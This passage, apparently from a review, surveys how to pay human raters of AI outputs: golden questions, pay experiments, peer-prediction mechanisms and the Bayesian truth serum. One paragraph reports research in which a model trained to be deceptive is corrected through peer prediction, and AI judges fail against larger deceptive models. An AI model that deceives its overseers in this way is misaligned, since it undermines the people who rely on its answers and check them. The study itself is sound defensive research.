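Going from 10 to 100 golden questions cuts this quantity by a factor of about 4.5. Averaging a payment over the golden questions, with no threshold, makes the loss shrink faster, in proportion to 1/n, but gives the company less control over how much effort raters put in. Both results concern raters who dislike risk. For raters indifferent to risk, a single golden question would be enough, as in the one-check-in-a-thousand plan.

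The model implies two practical criteria for golden questions. Their answers must be nearly certain, since otherwise a thoughtful rater can fail them. They must also look like the rest of the work, or raters will save their effort for them. Liu and colleagues suggest finding such questions automatically by picking the pairs on which an existing reward model is most confident. They tested one reward model on six preference datasets. In most of them, when they took the tenth of pairs on which the model was most confident, its preference matched the recorded one more than 90% of the time.

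That agreement does not show that the recorded preference was correct. A reward model trained on the preferences of people who favour polished answers will favour them too, with high confidence, and golden questions chosen this way could reward raters for making the same error. Liu and colleagues suggest that human experts filter the candidates, which would help if the experts take the time to check the facts.

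They also ran an experiment with 90 raters on Prolific. Each rater chose which response was safer in each of nine pairs. Two of the pairs were golden questions, and raters who got both right earned a bonus worth half their base pay. For 45 of the raters, these two pairs looked like the others. The other 45 saw the same two pairs labelled as attention checks, with an instruction on which response to select.

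| Type of golden question | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, raters who passed | Accuracy, raters who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Looked like the other pairs | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Told raters what to select | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The disguised questions separated good raters from poor ones somewhat better, with a gap of 11 points compared with 7. With 45 people in each group, the difference between those gaps could easily be due to chance. Two questions are also a weak test, since a rater who guesses at random passes both a quarter of the time. The experiment does show that golden questions help to identify careful raters. But because every rater could earn the bonus, it cannot show whether paying for correct answers made anyone more careful.

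### Does pay improve accuracy?

*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) varied the pay of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In the first experiment, 1,000 workers looked for 20 spelling mistakes that the researchers had planted in an article. All earned $0.50, and some were offered another $1 if they found at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers had found. Workers offered the bonus found 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers who were not.

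Workers who got the extra $1 unconditionally improved by the same amount, which seems to contradict the idea that pay has to depend on results. Ho and colleagues think these workers feared having their work rejected and tried harder because they had more to lose. Consistent with this, workers who were guaranteed payment after finding a single mistake found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without the guarantee. The conditional bonus also cost less, at a total of $0.97 per worker compared with $1.50 for the unconditional one.

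A five-cent bonus made little difference, while workers found about 1.4 more mistakes for each extra dollar of bonus. Targets of 25% and 75% of the mistakes worked about equally well, but requiring workers to find all of them did not clearly help, perhaps because some gave up.

A conditional bonus also made workers better at spotting differences between pictures. It made no clear difference to copying out handwriting, where workers already got 95% of words right and had little room to improve. Accuracy at transcribing short recordings of heavily accented speech was only 75%, but, more surprisingly, the bonus did not improve it, apparently because listening for longer did not make the words clearer.

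Ho and colleagues call a task effort-responsive if more effort produces better work. They offer a simple test, in which the designer runs a small pilot at fixed pay and compares the time people spend with the quality of their work. In the proofreading task, each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more mistakes found, while in the two transcription tasks time and quality were unrelated. This is only a correlation, since skilled workers may also be slower or faster, but such a pilot would cost little and could save a designer from paying for effort that doesn't improve the work.

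Perhaps the bonuses were too small. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested that possibility with 1,236 university students in Nairobi. Some could earn about $130 for a correct answer, more than their typical monthly income, and others about $1.30. In one question, students had to estimate how likely a woman who tests positive for a disease is to have it. The disease affects 1% of women, and the test detects 80% of cases but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. The answer is about 8%, and most people guess far too high.

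The larger bonus increased the time students spent by about 40%. On two trick questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which have an intuitive answer that a little thought shows to be wrong, correct answers rose from roughly 38% to 48%. The other five types of task showed no statistically clear improvement. Across the experiment, an extra minute of thought was associated with only about one percentage point more correct answers. If that relationship were causal, a rater whose time is worth $30 an hour and whose answers are checked 10% of the time would need a $500 bonus to make the extra minute worthwhile.

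These mistakes are shared errors, and a large bonus barely reduced them. Students were also fairly confident in their answers whatever the stakes, which suggests that many did not know they needed to think differently. Most of the tasks, though, were short puzzles that depended more on finding a better approach than on having more information. A bonus may help more when a rater can look something up, such as a drug interaction, because an extra twenty minutes may supply the missing fact.

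Newer experiments with AI assistance also had mixed results. Jain and colleagues found that a bonus for accuracy neither raised raters' overall accuracy nor reduced their over-reliance on the AI assistant, though it seemed to help on harder items. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), money at stake made participants ask for AI advice less often, and those with access to it gave more correct answers. But the money did not restore their willingness to say that they didn't know, which had almost disappeared once AI advice was available. Raters with an AI assistant may therefore rarely use a "cannot assess" button, even when a wrong answer costs them money.

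### Someone has to know the answer

Gold questions, spot checks and sentinel tasks all need someone who can tell which judgements are right, and for many AI outputs that person is expensive. If a specialist needs two working days to check one of OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts, a set of 20 gold questions takes 40 working days to prepare, and raters may recognise the questions after the first round. Designers can manage with fewer spot checks by combining them with payments for agreement between raters, but someone still has to get those checks right.

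Designers with too few experts will be tempted to use easy items as gold questions. Raters who notice this can work carefully on the items that look easy and guess on the rest, and they would still score very well on the gold questions because hard items are almost never checked.

A wrong answer key is worse than none. If the person who settled the ibuprofen comparison was also misled by the polished answer, a rater who looks up the interaction and chooses the correct answer loses the bonus. When specialists hold different standards, as the three psychiatrists did, the key records one person's view, and the others lose money by reporting theirs. Some outputs have no key when the rater's work is due, such as a proof that nobody has managed to follow or a reassuring reply whose harm appears years later.

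## Paying raters for agreeing with each other

Designers who have no answer key can still compare raters with each other. Two people who judge the same pair of answers about ibuprofen have read the same text, so what one finds helps predict what the other will find. Peer prediction uses this by paying raters according to how their reports relate to other raters' reports. No expert has to check the answers, so designers can apply it to every item. But raters can agree for reasons unrelated to quality.

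### Paying for a match

The simplest scheme, output agreement, pays a bonus B whenever a rater's report matches that of a randomly chosen peer. Liu and Chen (2016), in *Learning to Incentivize*, worked out how large the bonus has to be on questions with two possible answers. With a₁ and a₀ again standing for the accuracy of careful and careless raters, and c for the cost of care, a rater whose peer is careful gains from taking care when

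B × (2a₁ − 1) × (a₁ − a₀) ≥ c.

With the figures used for spot checks (90% and 60% accuracy, $3 of effort), the bonus has to be $12.50, compared with $100 when an expert checks a tenth of the items. A careful rater then earns an average of $10.25 per item and a careless one $7.25. Liu and Chen also show that paying raters for matching the majority of a large enough group, instead of a single peer, lowers both the bonus and the total payment.

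But suppose every rater picks the left-hand answer without reading. They all match, and each earns $12.50 for no work, while careful raters keep only $7.25 after the cost of their effort. No rater gains by being the only one who reads, because they would sometimes disagree with the rest. This is an uninformative equilibrium, meaning that the reports carry no information about the items. Liu and Chen acknowledge that their scheme allows this equilibrium and that workers earn more in it.

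Output agreement also penalises knowledge that other raters lack. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) gives the example of the question of which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine, so someone who knows this and wants to match a peer should say Florida. A rater who has looked up lisinopril and expects 60 of every 100 raters to pick the polished, wrong answer has the same incentive. With a $12.50 bonus, the rater earns $7.50 on average by picking the wrong answer and $5 by reporting the truth.

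Honesty is an equilibrium under output agreement only if each rater always thinks a peer is more likely to have reached the same conclusion as the rater than any other. This strong condition fails on the items where a well-informed minority matters most.

### Turning a report into a prediction

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) presents a way to pay people for reporting a minority opinion. A buyer who gets bad service from a seller with an excellent record will still expect the next buyer to be happy, but should be less confident of it than before. A payment rule can use that change in confidence.

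In Miller and colleagues' example, half of all products are of high quality. Raters find a high-quality product good 85% of the time and a low-quality one good 45% of the time, so they find 65% of all products good. A rater who found a product good can work out that the next rater has a 71% chance of finding it good too. For a rater who found it bad, the chance is 54%. Since both chances are above half, a rater paid for output agreement would say "good" in either case.

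Under the 2005 method, the rater still reports only "good" or "bad". The designer converts the report into the matching prediction, 71% or 54%, and uses a proper scoring rule to pay the rater for the prediction's accuracy. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a logarithmic rule, but any proper rule works. With the quadratic rule and a $10 stake, the payments are as follows.

| Report | Implied prediction that the peer says "good" | Pay if the peer says "good" | Pay if the peer says "bad" | Average for a rater who found it bad |
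|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bad" | 54% | $7.88 | $7.08 | $7.52 |
| "Good" | 71% | $9.16 | $4.96 | $7.23 |

The rater earns more by reporting honestly, even though the report probably won't match another rater's. The rater doesn't have to calculate anything, but does have to trust the designer's conversion.

To make the conversion, the designer has to know the 50%, 85% and 45%, and the raters have to share those beliefs, so the method is not detail-free. Miller and colleagues discuss estimating the figures from past reviews. But a new kind of output from a new AI system may have no past reviews, and if earlier raters were careless, the estimates will be wrong.

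The incentive to do the work is also weak in this example. With a $10 stake, a rater who says "good" without looking earns only about 11 cents less than one who looks and reports honestly, so the stake would have to be about $280 to cover $3 of effort. If all raters say "good" without looking, each earns $9.16, while honest raters average about $7.80 before subtracting the cost of their effort.

### Subtracting agreement across different items

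Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, removed the profit from giving the same answer every time. Their method needs raters who each judge several similar items. Call two of them Alice and Bob. Alice gains a point if she and Bob agree on an item they both judged. She loses a point if her report on another item agrees with Bob's report on a different one, where any agreement must be a coincidence. On average she earns

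P(agree on the same item) − P(agree on different items).

If everyone always picks the left-hand answer, both probabilities are 100% and the payment is zero. If raters are instead careful and 90% accurate, on items where each answer is right half of the time, they agree on 82% of shared items and 50% of unrelated ones, which gives 0.32 points. A careless rater who is 60% accurate earns 0.08 points against a careful peer. At $12.50 a point, the careful rater averages $4 and the careless one $1, and the $3 difference just covers the effort. Output agreement had to pay $10.25 for the same work. A rater can lose $12.50 on a single item, so a designer would want to add up the points over a large batch and also pay a fixed fee.

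For questions with two possible answers, Dasgupta and Ghosh's method makes careful, honest work an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays raters more. The proof assumes that raters' findings are positively correlated and that the items look alike before anyone examines them. Papers on peer prediction call such a method detail-free, but the designer still has to know the cost of effort to set the payment at $12.50 a point.

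Raters could also earn the same amount by all reporting the opposite of what they found. According to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (Zheng, Yu and Chen, 2021), later multi-task methods also have this problem of relabelled answers, unless the designer knows more about how the findings are distributed. It seems a minor worry in practice, because a few gold questions would expose a group that always picked the worse answer.

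Real raters do not solve for equilibria and may just try different ways of answering and repeat what pays. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) proves that, for questions with two possible answers, participants who learn from their payments in certain ways end up reporting truthfully under this kind of rule.

### Stronger guarantees

Questions with more than two answers are harder because different answers can support each other. On a five-point scale, "A slightly better" from one rater supports "A much better" from another. An extension of Dasgupta and Ghosh's method, called correlated agreement, handles this by paying for any pair of answers that occurs more often when two raters judge the same item than when they judge different items. The designer has to know which pairs those are or estimate them from a large number of reports.

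Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, avoids the estimation. Suppose Alice and Bob each compare the same ten pairs of answers, and the designer splits the pairs into two batches of five. For each batch, the designer counts how often both chose A, both chose B, only Alice chose A, and only Bob chose A. The score for the batch is

(both A × both B) − (only Alice A × only Bob A),

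which is the determinant of the two-by-two table of counts. If the counts in the first batch are 2, 2, 1 and 0, the score is 4. If they are 3, 1, 0 and 1 in the second, the score is 3. Alice's payment is the product of the two scores, 12. Had she chosen A every time, "both B" and "only Bob A" would be zero in both batches, and so would her payment.

Multiplying the scores from two batches also avoids penalizing raters with opposite tastes. If Alice tends to like what Bob dislikes, their scores in both batches tend to be negative, so the product tends to be positive. With C possible answers, the method needs at least 2C items, so four are enough for a choice between two answers and ten for a five-point scale.

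Kong proves that honest reporting gives a rater the highest average payment whatever the other raters do. Each rater also earns at least as much when everyone is honest as under any other pattern of reports, and more than under an uninformative one. But the analysis assumes that raters already have their information and needed no effort to get it. Kong points out that no such scheme can make effort worthwhile regardless of what others do, because a rater gains nothing from examining the output if nobody else examines it.

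All of these guarantees concern average payments, so they suit raters who value each extra dollar equally. Many don't, and companies often pay a bonus only to people whose score passes a cut-off. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can undermine honesty. One existing scheme pays more for agreeing on rare answers. If a tenth of outputs are unsafe, two raters who both say "unsafe" might earn ten points each, while two who both say "safe" earn about one. Someone who needs ten points to keep their job should then call everything unsafe, because this gives them the best chance of a large score even though it lowers their average.

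Zhang and colleagues therefore look for a stronger property. When a rater's peer is honest, honesty should give the rater at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as any other strategy. Anyone who prefers higher scores would then choose to be honest, whether or not they dislike risk. One way to achieve this is to let the score set the rater's chance of winning a fixed prize in a lottery, because raters then care only about that chance. However, the lottery adds a lot of noise and weakens the link between a rater's effort and their pay.

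Their better solution, enforced agreement, applies to questions with two answers. The designer decides in advance how often each answer should appear, for example 50 times each in 100 items. If a rater reports "A" 70 times, the mechanism changes 20 of those reports, picked at random, to "B" and then pays for simple matches, so reporting the popular answer too often no longer helps. The proof requires positively correlated findings and does not extend to three or more answers.

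*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar guarantee for rankings, and feedback on language models is one of its motivating cases. Ranking four answers means comparing six pairs, and the mechanism pays a rater for each pair that a peer put in the same order. Honest ranking is optimal for anyone who prefers more money to less, provided that each comparison is more likely to agree with a peer's than to disagree, whatever else the rater knows. Several standard statistical models of ranking satisfy this condition because their raters all see the same true order and differ only in how noisily they see it. These models don't cover a pharmacist who expects the other raters to be misled by the polished answer.

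*Carrot and Stick* (2024) covers the sparser case in which each rater compares only one pair. Chen and colleagues describe a mechanism that scores each comparison against those of two other raters who judged related pairs.

| Mechanism | What the designer must know about raters' beliefs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | That raters expect peers to share their conclusion | Honesty is an equilibrium |
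| Miller and colleagues | How common each finding is and how findings are related | Honesty is an equilibrium |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | Only that findings are positively correlated | Careful honesty is an equilibrium, and none pays more |
| Kong | Nothing | Honesty pays best on average, whatever others do |
| Enforced agreement | Only that findings are positively correlated | If peers are honest, honesty gives the best chance of any score |

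### When raters agree on the wrong thing

The guarantees for multi-task methods assume that each rater gets a single piece of information about each item. Real raters notice many things, some of which are easy to see and agree on, such as length or tone. Kong and Schoenebeck illustrate the problem with students grading essays. Half of the essays are of good quality, half are well written and half are long. A student who tries to judge an essay's quality is right 70% of the time. A student who judges how well it is written is right 90% of the time, and everyone can tell its length.

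If two students both judge quality, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. Chance agreement is 50% in each case, so Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule pays the following amounts.

| What both students check | Accuracy | Agreement | Multi-task payment | Effort for a quick grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 70% | 58% | 0.08 | 5 |
| Writing style | 90% | 82% | 0.32 | 2 |
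| Length | 100% | 100% | 0.50 | 1 |

Checking an essay's length takes the least effort and is the least useful check, because length is unrelated to quality in this example. Yet it pays more than six times as much as judging quality. Kong's determinant rule widens the gap, because its average payment is proportional to the square of these figures. Under that rule, checking the writing pays 16 times as much as judging quality, and checking the length pays 39 times as much.

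Honest grading isn't an equilibrium in this example. Quality and writing go together in 80% of essays, and the writing is easier to judge. If everyone else honestly reports on quality, a student who reports only on the writing agrees with them 59.6% of the time, compared with 58% for a student who reports honestly on quality. So even a student who has already done all the work of judging quality would earn more by reporting on the writing instead.

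Raters of AI outputs can coordinate on many signals that take little effort to check. Showing each rater the two answers in a random order stops them from coordinating on the left-hand answer, but they can all still pick the longer one. They don't need to discuss it, since picking the longer answer may be the easiest thing to do. Agreement would then rise to 100%, which a developer could easily mistake for better data.

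Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that changing the payment formula cannot guarantee that raters do best by judging quality rather than something easier, such as length. Their theorem covers every mechanism for three or more raters that uses only their reports and is designed without knowledge of how the signals are distributed. Such a mechanism might pay more for reports on quality than for reports on length with one set of essays. But in another set the statistics could be swapped, so that judgements of length vary between raters as judgements of quality did, and vice versa. Because the mechanism uses only the reports, it would then pay more for length. If judging length also takes no effort, raters prefer it even when the payments are equal.

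The theorem shows that such cases exist for every mechanism, but not that raters always prefer the signal that takes less effort. Honest work can still pay best if raters agree on quality much more than on anything else, and if that extra agreement earns them enough to make up for the extra effort. Checking simple arithmetic may meet this condition. The safety researchers who judged research proposals were far from meeting it, since they agreed only 53% of the time.

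Kong and Schoenebeck propose paying raters for agreeing about quality among essays of the same length and standard of writing, so that features that take little effort to judge can no longer produce the agreement. Little information is left once those features are known, so the payment for it has to be very large. In their example, the cheapest effective scheme weights information about quality at about 424 and information about writing at 0.56. The designer also has to know which features take little effort to judge, or collect enough reports to work it out. Other remedies ask raters to predict what others will say.

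### Does peer prediction save on spot checks?

Because raters may settle on a signal that takes little effort to observe, one safeguard is to have an expert check some of the items. Gao and colleagues compared two schemes that pay raters for agreeing with the expert on checked items. For the remaining items, one scheme uses peer prediction and the other pays a flat amount. They proved that, under their assumptions, peer prediction never reduces the number of checks needed and can increase it, although they had expected a reduction.

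An example shows why. Let careful work cost $3 and be 90% accurate, let each answer be right half of the time, and let the designer pay $50 a point under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. Raters can also see something useless that splits the items evenly, such as whether the prompt has an odd number of words. On a checked item, a careful rater earns 0.4 points on average, or $20, and one who reports the useless signal earns nothing. With flat pay for unchecked items, the designer has to check a share q of items such that

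20q ≥ 3,

which is 15% of them.

Now add peer prediction on the unchecked items. Careful raters agree with each other 82% of the time and earn $16. Raters who all report the useless signal agree every time and earn $25. For careful work to be the better-paid pattern overall, the designer needs

20q + 16(1 − q) − 3 ≥ 25(1 − q),

which means checking at least 41% of items. Alternatively, the designer could check so many items that raters would abandon the useless signal even if everyone else kept reporting it, but in this example that takes 62%.

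Gao and colleagues prove the result for every mechanism of this type that they knew of in 2016, although for some the result requires a particular kind of scoring rule. They assume effort is all or nothing, and that the low-effort signal takes no effort to get and is identical for everyone. They also assume the designer wants as few checks as possible and doesn't mind how large the payments are, which makes sense for course grades or points on a website but less sense for a company paying in dollars.

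The most important assumption is Gao and colleagues' definition of success, which requires careful work to pay raters at least as well as any other equilibrium. If careful work only had to be an equilibrium, peer prediction would need no checks in the example above, because a rater who alone reported the useless signal would give up $13 an item and earn nothing. Whether the extra checking is necessary therefore depends on whether raters would actually settle on reporting the useless signal.

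Gao and colleagues describe one scheme in which the effect of the checks does spread further. Students are arranged in a tree. Trusted graders check the students at the top, and peer prediction determines the pay of those in each layer below. If the students at the top have enough reason to be honest, the only equilibrium is for students in every layer to be honest. The scheme requires every student to know which layer they are in.

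Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) replied in *Spot Check Equivalence* that their findings "refute, or at least qualify" the claim that peer prediction makes things worse. They measure a peer-prediction scheme by the share of items an expert would have to check to motivate raters equally well. A scheme with an equivalence of 0.2 motivates raters as well as checking a fifth of the items. They cite earlier simulations in which peer prediction was competitive with this level of checking, provided raters were already working reasonably hard.

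Their model asks a different question. Raters choose how hard to work on a continuous scale and compete for prizes, and the designer wants to get a given level of effort for the least money. In the simplest example, two raters compete for one prize, and the prize needed to sustain their effort generally grows in proportion to

√(1 + σ²),

where σ² is the noise that scoring adds to the natural variation in the quality of their work. Checking more items reduces this noise, and comparing reports with those of more or better peers can reduce it too. If σ² falls from 3 to 0, the prize can be half as large.

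But Xu and colleagues assume that raters truthfully report a signal that becomes more accurate with effort. Raters in their model can't choose to report the length instead, so the two results are compatible. Peer prediction can be a cheap way to reward extra effort from raters who are already trying to judge quality, but a poor way to stop them from switching to something easier.

### What people do

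Experiments have produced mixed results. Gao, Mao, Chen and Adams tested peer prediction with human players in *Trick or Treat* (2014), and the players colluded on uninformative equilibria, according to Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown's summary. The same summary lists three studies, from 2011, 2012 and 2014, in which people reported truthfully. The laboratory result shows that people can find uninformative equilibria and have a financial reason to stay in them. It doesn't show how often paid raters would do the same on real work, where they may care about the task and may not know who their peers are.

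A signal that is easy to spot, such as length, could make coordination easier than it was in a game, since strangers who all want to finish quickly may each pick the longer answer without planning to collude. But raters who don't know how their pay is calculated may not realise that they earn money by agreeing. A company that relies on their ignorance would have to expect it to wear off, especially among people who do this work full time and compare notes.

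### Preference data and AI judges

*Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* (Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, 2025) aims to design a mechanism for the comparisons used in RLHF. Its model lets annotators choose how much effort to make and whether to report honestly, and it uses the same assumptions about preferences as reward models do. The paper defines three properties that a good mechanism should have: Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility, ω-Bayes-Nash Incentive Compatibility and Effort Competitiveness. It then proposes a framework called Acyclic Peer Agreement.

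The definitions usefully state what a designer would want, but the proposal did not prove that the mechanism has any of the three properties. Manyika and colleagues wrote only that they "hope to prove" it. Any proof would also have to account for signals that take raters little effort to observe. When raters can report on several features of an answer and the designer knows nothing about how those features are distributed, Gao and colleagues' theorem rules out a guarantee that honest work always pays best.

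Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to AI models instead of people. Several models answer the same question. A separate and possibly much weaker model, called the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer (the target) is, first without help and then after reading another model's answer (the source). The source's score is

log P(target | source) − log P(target).

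If reading the source's answer raises the expert's estimate from 20% to 60%, the source scores log 3, or about 1.1. The idea is that a model that understands a problem can help predict other models' answers, including their mistakes, while a model that doesn't is less help in predicting a good answer.

Qiu and colleagues took a model with 8 billion parameters that had been trained to be deceptive, and trained it further on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers. This restored most of the truthfulness the model had lost, even when the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters, about 60 times fewer. When AI judges rated answers directly instead, they did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction became more resistant to deception as the size gap grew.

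These results are more encouraging than most evidence on people, partly because a researcher controls which models take part and can keep them from coordinating. The theory still assumes either that the models share prior beliefs or that many models and experts take part, with a representative spread of beliefs. It also gives each model one private answer to report or distort, much as the earlier papers gave each rater one signal. Models trained on similar text may share a misconception, and an answer that repeats it would help the expert predict the other models' answers.

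## Asking raters to predict what others will say

Paying raters to match a peer gives someone who knows that B is the right answer to a question about ibuprofen a reason to pick A, the popular answer. But the designer can ask raters both for their own choice and for a prediction of what others will choose. Differences between the predictions and the actual choices can reveal what the majority missed.

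### The surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes the "surprisingly popular" rule, which selects the answer that gets a larger share of the votes than raters predicted on average. Suppose 65% of raters choose A and 35% choose B, but their average prediction was that 25% would choose B. A majority vote would select A, while the surprisingly popular rule selects B because its share was ten points higher than predicted.

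To see why this can work, suppose raters know that a clumsy warning convinces roughly 35% of raters when it is correct and 14% when it is a false alarm. Before reading, they think the two cases are equally likely. A rater who finds the warning convincing is then 71% confident in B and predicts that 29% of raters will choose it. A rater who doesn't is 57% confident in A and predicts that 23% will choose B. Because neither rater is certain, both predictions fall between 14% and 35%. The actual share choosing B is 35% if B is right and 14% if A is right, so in both cases the right answer gets more votes than raters predicted.

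Prelec and colleagues prove that in a large group of ideally rational people, the rule always picks the answer that best fits the evidence the group holds. They also prove that no method based only on votes and confidence can do this. They illustrate this with two statements, that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (false, the capital is Harrisburg) and that Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (true). In an idealised version of the example, both statements get the same votes with the same confidence, so a method that uses only those can't tell which statement is true.

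| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes share | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

Only the predictions differ. People who know about Harrisburg also know that most others will say Philadelphia.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items, and it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. On items where people had stated their confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than majority vote and 24.2% fewer than votes weighted by confidence. It also made 22.2% fewer than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence, though this difference could be due to chance.

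The rule cut errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general-knowledge questions answered by 39 Mechanical Turk workers. The average prediction was between 40% and 60% on 81% of the general-knowledge items, compared with 22% of the items in the other studies. Predictions that close to an even split rarely overturn a majority. Raters who have never seen a particular kind of AI output may be equally unsure how others will judge it.

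The surprisingly popular rule did well at a task that resembles looking for rare faults. Gallery staff and other art professionals judged whether each of 90 artworks was worth more than $30,000. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of saying yes, but a majority of the panel said yes only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that most art is cheap and leaned towards the lower price, and a majority vote in effect counts that shared knowledge once per person. The rule classed a work as expensive when about 25% of the panel did. In the same way, raters who know that most AI outputs are safe might outvote the few who spot a danger.

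Some people find the prediction too hard and say 50%. Prelec and colleagues point out that this moves the result towards the majority's answer. In the ibuprofen example, if 40% of raters said 50% and the others still averaged 25%, the average prediction for B would rise to 35% and B would lose its lead. The rule also needs a good number of people to judge the same item, but developers usually collect one or a few judgements of each pair.

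### The Bayesian truth serum

These experiments mostly tested how to combine answers, not how to make people honest. Some participants received a flat fee, and others could win bonuses for correct answers and accurate predictions. A rater who wants B to win could choose B and predict that very few others will, which would make B's actual share look more surprising.

Prelec had proposed a payment rule in 2004 that discourages this, the Bayesian truth serum. A rater who chooses answer k scores

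ln(xₖ / yₖ) + α × Σⱼ xⱼ ln(pⱼ / xⱼ).

Here xⱼ is the share of raters who chose answer j, yₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for answer k, and pⱼ is the rater's own prediction for answer j. The first part rewards choosing an answer that is more popular than raters collectively predicted. The second part, whose weight α the designer sets, is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

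In the ibuprofen example, if everyone else is honest, the first part works out as follows.

| Report | Score if B is right | Score if A is right | Average for a rater convinced by the warning | Average for a rater not convinced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | +0.34 | −0.53 | +0.09 | −0.16 |
| A | −0.14 | +0.12 | −0.07 | +0.01 |

Each rater does best by reporting what they found. This includes the rater who was convinced, who would hide that view under output agreement because they expect only 29% of the others to agree.

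Prelec showed that honesty is an equilibrium when the group is large and raters start from the same beliefs. Unlike Miller and colleagues' method, his doesn't require the designer to know those beliefs, but the designer still has to know the cost of effort. In this example, a rater who reads the answers carefully scores only about 0.04 points more than one who picks A without looking. A point therefore has to be worth about $75 to cover $3 of effort, and an honest vote for B would then cost the rater $40 whenever A turned out to be right.

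The rule also does little to stop raters from coordinating. With α at 1, everyone's scores add up to zero, so honest raters as a group earn no more than raters who all pick the left-hand answer and predict that everyone will. Lowering α gives honest raters an advantage, but in the ibuprofen example that advantage never reaches 0.03 points per rater.

There is some evidence, from Frank and colleagues, that the method makes people more honest in online surveys. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), which cites this work, also describes a variant called choice-matching, in which part of a person's score depends on the predictions of others who gave the same answer. Someone who lies about their answer is therefore scored partly on the predictions of people they have reason to think predict less well.

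### Paying for what a quick look misses

The Bayesian truth serum treats all answers alike, so it could pay raters for information about length as readily as for information about quality. Kong and Schoenebeck try to separate the two by assuming that careful raters know what careless ones will say. In their geography example, people who answer Maine expect most others to say Florida. Similarly, a student who has read an essay properly can predict the grade it would get from someone who checked only the grammar, but someone who checked only the grammar can rarely predict the grade a careful reader would give.

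Their hierarchical mechanism asks raters for their own judgement and, optionally, for the judgement someone would reach with less effort. It then pays separately for each level of information:

payment = Σₘ αₘ × I(rater's reports; peer's report at level m | peer's reports at lower levels).

I is mutual information, which measures how much one set of reports helps to predict another and is zero if they are unrelated. The vertical bar means that the mechanism counts only what the rater adds once the peer's lower-level reports are known. The designer sets a weight αₘ for each level.

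In the essay example, where ordinary peer prediction paid best for checking length, the information figures are as follows.

| What the grader has checked | Information about all of a peer's reports | Information about the peer's quality report, beyond length and writing |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.6931 | 0 |
| Length and writing | 0.9190 | 0.0041 |
| Length, writing and quality | 0.9305 | 0.0115 |

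If the designer pays equally for all information, a grader who judges both writing and quality earns about 1% more than one who judges only the writing, but puts in more than twice the effort. Judging both provides 2.8 times as much of the information in the last column, so the mechanism gives that column a large weight.

With the lowest-paying weights that work, a grader earns 5 units for judging quality and 1.86 for judging only the writing. Two of the ten graders in the example are quick. Judging quality takes them 5 units of effort, which the payment just covers, while judging only the writing takes them 2, which is more than they would earn. The other eight would need 10 units of effort to judge quality and are better off doing nothing. The mechanism needs at least two people who find the hardest work worth doing, because each is paid by comparison with the other.

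For comparisons of AI outputs, a designer could collect many pairs in which a quick look favours A, and apply Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment within that group. Suppose A is better in 70% of these pairs and careful raters are 90% accurate. Two careful raters give the same answer 82% of the time on the same pair and about 55% of the time on different pairs, so they earn the difference, 0.27 points on average. A rater who only takes a quick look always says A. This matches a careful peer's answer 66% of the time whether the pairs are the same or different, so the quick rater earns nothing on average.

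Kong and Schoenebeck also have a version for a single question, in which raters report their answers and predict what others will say at each level of effort. A proper scoring rule pays them for accurate predictions. Someone who has looked up the map can predict the answers of both guessers and people who checked, while a guesser can predict only those of other guessers. The mechanism also deducts money when two people report the same information but make different predictions, which discourages guessers from claiming to have checked. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that honesty is an equilibrium if people share prior beliefs and different information always leads to different predictions.

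Careful raters do not always know what careless ones will say. A pharmacist may have forgotten how a drug warning reads to someone without training. When a doctor and a statistician read an AI's summary of a clinical trial, each may know something the other doesn't, so neither is above the other in the hierarchy. Kong and Schoenebeck acknowledge that the assumption also fails if careless raters coordinate on something irrelevant, such as the third letter of the third word. A careful rater would have no reason to notice that letter, so the mechanism could not subtract its effect.

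The version for small batches of items also requires everyone to know the hierarchy in advance. Another version learns it from the reports, but its analysis assumes an unlimited number of items. The paper contains no experiments.

One of its suggestions would be easy to try. The designer gives some raters 15 seconds and others enough time to do the job well, then values the careful reports for what they add to the quick ones. The designer doesn't have to guess what careless raters would say, because the quick reports provide examples. Kong and Schoenebeck add that machine learning could supply the quick judgements instead. This approach might help with a problem Xu and colleagues describe, in which raters don't bother to distinguish truthful answers from ones that merely sound authoritative. The quick judgements would reflect the authoritative tone, and the designer would pay careful raters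 for what they found beyond it.

### Forecasting other forecasters

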